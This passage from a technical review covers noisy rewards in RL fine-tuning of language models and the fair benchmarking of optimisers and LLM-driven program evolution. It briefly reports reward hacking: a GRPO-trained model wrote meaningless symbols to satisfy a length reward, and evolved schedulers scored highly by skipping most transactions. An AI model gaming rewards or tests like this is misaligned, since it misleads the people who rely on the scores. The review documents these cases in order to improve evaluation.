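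Unlike a random flip, a wrong reference answer rejects every right answer to that problem and accepts one particular wrong answer. Zhu and Kang took most of their wrong references from the model's own mistakes, so the model already tended to give them. When every reference was wrong, the average training reward was 149% higher than with clean data, but accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower on the three groups of benchmarks. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With 10% wrong references, accuracy was 1.5% lower than with clean data.

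Using random numbers as reference answers did more harm, reducing accuracy below the untrained model's. Few responses match a random number, but when only one in a group does, GRPO gives it a very large advantage, which may have contributed to the drop in accuracy.

Zhu and Kang also studied natural errors in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 of them. Across five base models, training on the original 600 gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

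The effect of wrong labels also depends on the base model. Rahman and colleagues corrupted up to 90% of the labels and found that Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science, subjects their pretraining had covered well. Llama on mathematics and Qwen on unfamiliar graph puzzles did worse once half the labels were wrong. Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast at every noise level, which suggests the model was memorising the wrong labels. Further pretraining on mathematics, followed by fine-tuning on worked reasoning, let a Llama model improve where it had previously failed.

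Standard remedies for mislabelled data are hard to apply to noisy rewards. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) explains that many remedies estimate how often each class gets mistaken for another, but free-form answers have no fixed classes. Others keep the examples with the smallest training loss. In GRPO, the loss is zero when all responses to a prompt are right or all are wrong, so this rule would keep prompts from which the model learns nothing.

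### Random rewards and the Qwen models

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. In theory, a model should learn nothing from random rewards, because a reward that ignores the response has 1 − a − b = 0. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

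*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's clipping. Suppose clipping keeps the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one between 0.8 and 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, but clipping blocks decreases below 0.72. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, and clipping blocks some of the downward pushes but none of the upward ones. The model therefore does more of what it already tends to do. For Qwen, this included reasoning in the style of computer code, which was correlated with higher accuracy.

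The replies offer other explanations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On new problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links the effect to particular layers that switch the model to memorised answers. However, it counts as leaked any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include questions the model had really learned to solve.

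*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* describes a related argument that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and that strong models outside the Qwen family can gain too. According to the review, the cause is unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

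Two further replies question the size of the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat standard prompting with a few worked examples, which can raise the starting score without any training. Zhu and Kang re-examined Shao and colleagues' experiment, in which training on "incorrect" labels had raised accuracy by about 24 points. They found that at least 16% of those labels were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had marked equivalent answers as different.

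The random-reward result is therefore weak evidence that training tolerates noise. A developer can test for the effect by training once with random rewards and evaluating on a benchmark released after the model.

### When an accurate reward teaches slowly

Training can also be slow when the reward is free of errors. If a reward model gives almost the same score to every response the language model is likely to write, the advantages before normalisation are tiny. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time to reach a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore makes training at least about ten times slower, other things being equal.

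The paper tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treated a strong reward model's score as the truth. The researchers trained five proxy reward models on different mixes of data and made a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The sixth ranked every pair of responses correctly, but its reward variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. The other five correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses, yet training with them raised the true reward faster than training with the sixth.

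After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. In the first few passes, training on some proxies raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did, but with longer training the proxies' gains levelled off earlier and could reverse.

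Variance in the rewards helps training only if it comes from real differences in quality, since random errors increase it too. The variance also depends on the language model, so no reward model was best for all of them. The compressed reward model would be ideal for best-of-N sampling, though, because only the order of the scores matters there.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the variance for a prompt is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.01 at 1% or 99%. Rahman and colleagues therefore trained only on problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can enlarge small differences along with the noise in them.

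### Evolution strategies compared with GRPO

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with GRPO on Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 950 = 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 points, compared with 21.4 for GRPO with the same number of evaluations. They tuned GRPO separately for each model but used the same ES settings for all of them.

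In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with the same ES code and a different implementation of GRPO. The table shows Countdown accuracy (%) for the two models in both studies.

| Model | Study | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
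| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The GRPO results changed much more than the ES results, so the original advantage of ES may be largely due to a weak GRPO baseline. Over four tasks, GRPO did better than ES in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. Abdi and colleagues describe ES as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, but it was 22 points behind with Llama on Countdown.

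*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports results more favourable to ES with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. ES trained for 300 iterations beat GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. With 100 iterations it led on three, but two of those leads were only 0.6 points, within sampling error for 2,000 test questions. The paper reports GRPO at only one training length, so these figures don't show which method is better for equal compute.

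ES moved the weights about 90 times as far as GRPO did. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk, because most directions in weight space hardly affect the reward and the update along them is pure noise. The squared distance should then be α²dT/N for step size α, d weights, T iterations and N copies. With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, T = 100 and N = 30, the predicted distance is 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. Nearly all of the movement was therefore noise, even with rewards that a program could check. Less accurate rewards wouldn't increase the distance, because ES normalises the scores, but they would reduce the useful part of each step.

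This drift may explain why ES damaged other abilities. When Hoy and colleagues trained on four tasks in turn, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But instruction-following improved by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues found that accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, kept falling, by up to about 10%, after ES had stopped improving on Countdown. Using more copies would reduce the drift but require more evaluations.

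None of these accuracy comparisons added errors to the rewards, so they don't show whether ES or GRPO copes better with an unreliable verifier. The nearest evidence is another experiment by Qiu and colleagues, who rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for matching the length of a short reference answer. With little or no KL penalty, the model sometimes learned to write short strings of meaningless symbols when trained with GRPO. It didn't do this in any run with ES, even without a penalty. They suggest that ES avoids such tricks because a trick has to keep working when the weights are randomly changed. But a stronger KL penalty also prevented this under GRPO, and the experiment covers only one model and one simple reward.

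## How should optimisers be tuned and compared when every score is noisy?

Choosing an optimiser's settings, such as its population size or step length, is itself a noisy optimisation problem. The candidates are settings, and each evaluation is a complete run of the optimiser. If the optimiser makes random choices, two runs with the same settings can end at different solutions even on an exact objective. A noisy objective adds further variation.

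The best-scoring of many settings tends to look better than it is. Suppose 33 settings are equally good, final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10, and each setting gets 15 runs. Each setting's mean score then has a standard error of 2.6, and the best of the 33 means will be, on average, about 5.4 points better than the true mean.

In *Analyzing the Impact of Undersampling on the Benchmarking and Configuration*, Vermetten, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied this effect on 24 noise-free test functions, so all the variation came from the optimiser, a version of CMA-ES. For each function, a tuning program typically tried more than 200 settings, and the researchers then ran each one another 200 times. On some of the harder functions, the program recommended settings that were 10% or more worse than the best one it had tried. The researchers also simulated choosing among 33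 good settings by mean score. Even with 50 runs per setting, the chosen setting was at least 10% worse than the best one on some functions.

Rare bad runs caused much of the trouble. Suppose lower scores are better, and setting A has a 90% chance of scoring 10 and a 10% chance of scoring 60, for a mean of 15. Setting B always scores 13. With five runs, there is a 59% chance that A has no bad run and so appears to beat B. A still looks better 21% of the time with 15 runs, and 11% with 50.

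A statistical test doesn't necessarily solve this. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, a common choice, compares ranks rather than means. A beats B in 90% of single comparisons, so with enough runs the test would show a significant result in favour of A. The t-test does compare means, but it assumes roughly normal scores. On one of Vermetten and colleagues' functions, both tests exceeded their nominal 5% error rate, even for some settings whose means differed by up to 60%. The t-test made fewer errors but was more often inconclusive.

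More runs don't help if the score has a fixed error, so settings affected by that error must be tuned with true labels. In best-of-N, the average reward-model score of the chosen response never falls as N grows, so a developer who tunes N by that score will pick the largest value tested. In the earlier example where the top-scoring 1% of responses were poor, the developer could choose N = 256 over N = 12, although N = 12 gave a far higher true reward.

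### Racing: F-Race and irace

Like sequential halving, racing saves runs by dropping weak settings early, but it drops them only when a statistical test finds enough evidence. *ParamILS* (2014) and *Tuning metaheuristics by sequential optimization of regression models* (2018) describe the best-known version, F-Race:

1. Draw a new problem instance and run every surviving setting on it.
2. Rank the settings within each instance, and use a Friedman test to check whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
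3. If they do, compare the best setting with each of the others and drop those that are significantly worse.
4. Repeat until few settings remain or the budget runs out.

For k settings and n instances, with R̄ⱼ as the average rank of setting j, the Friedman statistic is

Q = [12n/(k(k + 1))]·Σ(R̄ⱼ − (k + 1)/2)².

Suppose settings A, B and C have average ranks of 1.33, 1.67 and 3 after three instances. Q is then 4.7, below the usual threshold of about 6 for three settings, so all three stay. If the average ranks are the same after six instances, Q is 9.3. C is now significantly worse than A and drops out, while A and B continue.

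Because all settings are tested on the same instances, a hard instance doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage. But ranks don't reflect the size of a difference, so a setting that occasionally fails badly can survive.

F-Race can only choose among the settings it starts with. The program irace, which Vermetten and colleagues used, also generates new ones:

1. Draw random settings and race them, with a minimum number of runs before the first elimination.
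2. End the race when only a few settings survive, or when its share of the budget runs out.
3. Draw new settings close to the survivors, favouring the better ones.
4. Race again, and repeat until the whole budget is gone.

In step 3, the survivor ranked r out of N becomes the parent of a new setting with probability 2(N − r + 1)/(N(N + 1)), according to *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021). For five survivors, the probabilities are 33%, 27%, 20%, 13% and 7%. According to *Non-Elitist Selection Can Improve the Performance of Irace* (2022), irace runs 2 + log₂(number of parameters) races, rounded down, so 14 parameters give five races. That paper calls irace's choice of survivors greedy and proposes a less greedy alternative.

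A setting that wins one race by luck could bias all the later races. The version in *the irace package* guards against this by ensuring that the settings it returns are those it has tested on the most instances.

Vermetten and colleagues simulated races among their 33 good settings. Racing and successive halving were much more reliable than choosing by the mean of the first few runs, though they used more runs. No method was best on every function, and losses could still exceed 20%. Races with the t-test did well partly because the test often failed to separate the settings, so these races lasted longer.

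The result also depends on the training instances. *irace-evo* (2025) warns that if the instances are too simple or too similar, irace may find no significant differences between settings, and the ones it chooses may work poorly on harder problems. Extra runs on the same instances can't correct this, just as repeated sampling can't correct for a small set of prompts.

### Counting evaluations and repeating runs

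In a fair comparison, every method gets the same number of evaluations, including those used for gradient estimates, repeats and noise estimates. Comparing methods after the same number of iterations would be misleading, because one generation of CR-CMA-ES may use 60 evaluations and another generation more than 600.

If only the new method in a comparison has been tuned, its advantage may come from the tuning. Shashaani, Eckman and Sanchez (2024), in *Data Farming the Parameters of Simulation-Optimization Solvers*, found that some settings of the trust-region method ASTRO-DF greatly affected how quickly and reliably it improved. They warn that researchers may report the settings that make a new method look good, and that a program's default settings may not come from extensive testing. Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking in Optimization*, recommend distinguishing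 an algorithm from the particular version and settings tested. For example, a poor result for one version of CMA-ES with a population of 8 is weak evidence against CMA-ES in general.

Each method also needs several complete runs. Simulating one run's final solution a thousand times measures that solution precisely but doesn't show how good the next run's solution will be. The results should include the spread and the worst runs as well as the mean, since SPSA's occasional failures in the 2017 comparison did not show in its median. Those failures matter to someone who can do only one run, but someone who can do ten and re-score the results may prefer a less consistent method that is sometimes excellent.

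Testing many pairs of methods produces false discoveries. If 20 independent comparisons are each tested at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Mattos, Bosch and Olsson (2020), in *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Optimization Algorithms with Benchmark Functions*, list not correcting for this among the common mistakes. Another is reporting a p-value without the size of the difference, because even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough runs. They recommend Bayesian models that estimate the difference and its uncertainty, so that readers can check whether the difference is large enough to matter.

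### Judging the recommended solution

Because scores are noisy, a search may evaluate an excellent solution but return a worse one. If researchers then record the best true value among all the candidates evaluated, they credit the method with a solution that its user would not have received.

Suppose two methods each have 1,000 evaluations. The candidates' true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. One method scores 1,000 random candidates once each, and the other scores 100 candidates ten times each. Both recommend the candidate with the highest mean score.

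| Method | Best true value visited | True value of the recommended candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates, one score each | 3.24 | 1.03 |
| 100 candidates, ten scores each | 2.51 | 1.82 |

The first method ranks higher when judged by the best value visited, although its recommendation is much worse. Its score of 3.24 would be the same at any noise level, so this measure doesn't test whether the method can handle noise.

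Halim and colleagues say that the noisy version of BBOB, a widely used set of test functions on the COCO platform, has this flaw. They say that COCO tracks only the best solution encountered, that its developers acknowledge the limitation, and that, to their knowledge, nobody has fixed it. They therefore built their own tests, which scored the solution that each algorithm proposed in every generation. This affected the results, because on one problem RA-CMA-ES found the optimum and then moved away from it. The flaw doesn't affect Vermetten and colleagues' study, which used the noise-free BBOB functions, where the scores show which of an algorithm's solutions is best.

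Problems with several objectives need a further adjustment, because the optimiser returns a set of trade-offs and the user picks one using noisy estimates. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) shows that a standard measure can improve just because the estimates are noisier. When the noise in one set of solutions was increased from 0.01 to 0.2, the measure improved from 12.7 to 7.1 (lower is better), because some solutions looked better than they were. Branke's corrected measure simulates the user's choice from the noisy estimates and then scores the true quality of the chosen solution. With the same increase in noise, it worsened from 13.0 to 13.4.

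### The SimOpt protocol

Eckman, Henderson and Shashaani (2021), in *Evaluating and Comparing Simulation-Optimization Algorithms*, set out a two-stage procedure for SimOpt, the library of test problems mentioned earlier. Searching and scoring use separate simulations:

1. Fix a budget of simulation runs and a starting solution for each problem.
2. Run each method several times from that starting solution, and record which solution it would recommend at every point in the budget. Each complete search is a macroreplication.
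3. When the searches are over, simulate the recommended solutions again with new random numbers. These postreplications don't count towards the budget.
4. Convert each result into the share of the original gap that remains, (f(X) − f(x*))/(f(x₀) − f(x*)), where X is the recommended solution, x₀ the starting one and x* the best one known.

Suppose an optimiser is minimising a cost that starts at 200 and could fall to 100. If it recommends a solution with a true cost of 130, 30% of the gap remains. If lucky simulations during the search had put that solution's cost at 115, using those scores would make the remaining gap look like 15%.

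If each of M searches gets N postreplications, and all the simulations are independent, the variance of the average final value is

V/M + W/(MN),

where V is the variance of true values between searches and W is the variance of a single simulation. With V = 100 and W = 900, 30 searches with 30 postreplications each give a standard error of 2.1. Ten times as many postreplications reduce it only to 1.9, while ten times as many searches with three postreplications each reduce it to 1.2.

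Plotting the remaining gap against the budget gives a progress curve. Shashaani and colleagues use three invented runs to show why no single number can summarise such curves. The first run improves slowly but finds the optimum after using 80% of its budget. The second halves the gap within 5% of the budget but never brings it below 20%. The third has the smallest average gap over the whole budget, at 0.21, compared with 0.69 for the first and 0.43 for the second. The best run depends on when the user needs the answer.

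The optimum is usually unknown, so x* is often just the best solution that any method has found. The procedure also doesn't cover constraints that have to be estimated by simulation.

### When the test problem favours a method

Eckman and colleagues prefer real simulations to test functions with artificial noise. Artificial problems run quickly and often have known optima, but their noise may behave unrealistically. In the extreme case, common random numbers would add the same error to every solution, which would only shift the function up or down, so a method that ignores noise would do very well. Halim and colleagues' main test problems were also artificial, though the size of the noise often varied between solutions.

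The limits on the variables can also favour a method by accident. In Halim and colleagues' tests, this happened with RA-CMA-ES on every version of the Weierstrass function, the only function with optima exactly on its limits. When RA-CMA-ES proposed points outside the permitted region, moving them to the nearest limit could put them on an optimum, so the algorithm reached one within a few generations. Setting limits that don't pass through an optimum would prevent this.

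Starting points can hide differences between methods. On two inventory problems, Dong and colleagues first found that all the methods performed about equally well, because the random starting points were already close to the optimum. When they started from poor solutions, the methods differed clearly, and random search did very badly on one of the problems, partly because it sampled from an unsuitable range.

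### Comparing language models that evolve programs

Comparisons of systems in which a language model evolves programs usually rely on one to three runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues ran three such systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. The table shows scores in thousandths on Cloudcast, where programs plan low-cost data transfers. Higher scores are better.

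| System | Average of single runs | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX has the worst average but the best single run. This can happen because methods with more variable results gain more from extra runs. If one method's results have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and another's have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2, the best of 40 runs averages about 12.2 for the first and 13.3 for the second. Each figure in the 40-run column is the score of one program, so another 40 runs might produce a different order.

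The best way to divide a budget into runs also varied between systems. With about 800 proposed programs on PRISM, a task about scheduling language-model requests, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 iterations. Giving both systems the same number of runs and iterations may therefore favour one of them.

On transaction scheduling, the ranking by best program partly reflected cheating. AdaEvolve came first with the program that scheduled one transaction out of 100. OpenEvolve came second with a program that skipped about 45 transactions in one of its three workloads. EvoX came last, although its best program was the only one of those ranked that scheduled every transaction.

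*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) then compared the same systems with independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from the task description alone. Earlier comparisons usually gave both methods the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt also contains the current program and some previous ones, so each proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. With equal numbers of programs, evolution used nearly six times as many tokens on average.

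The researchers replayed 600 logged runs, gave both methods the same number of tokens and removed programs that exploited the scorers. On 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, evolution then led sampling by 5% or less or, in one case, trailed slightly. On the other three, it led by 23% to 28%. All three involved the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The researchers suggest that editing a good solution keeps improving it on this task, whereas on the others a new attempt is almost as good.

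Removing exploits made the largest single difference. AdaEvolve's best transaction scheduler had scored about five times as high as the best sampled program, but it placed only 3 of 300 transactions. With exploits removed, AdaEvolve's advantage on this task was 2%. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of tokens instead of equal numbers of programs had a smaller effect. With exploits already removed, it reduced the average advantage over all 15 combinations from 9% to 7%. The 12 small advantages were already 6% or less with equal numbers of programs.

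A small percentage improvement can still be meaningful. On circle packing, two of the systems reached almost the same best score, 2.636, which may be close to the maximum, so a 4% lead could be most of the improvement available. Measuring the share of the remaining gap that each system closes, as SimOpt does, would make the tasks easier to compare.

The results may also understate evolution's advantage at larger budgets. The comparison stopped at 28 to 48 million tokens, when sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks but evolution was still improving. Counting all tokens equally probably favours sampling too, because many of evolution's extra tokens are prompt text, which providers usually charge less for than generated text. The main experiment used one language model, GPT-5 mini. The same difference between the two mathematical tasks appeared with Claude Haiku 4.5, but tests with a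 third model on the other tasks indicated that the size of the advantage also depends on the model.
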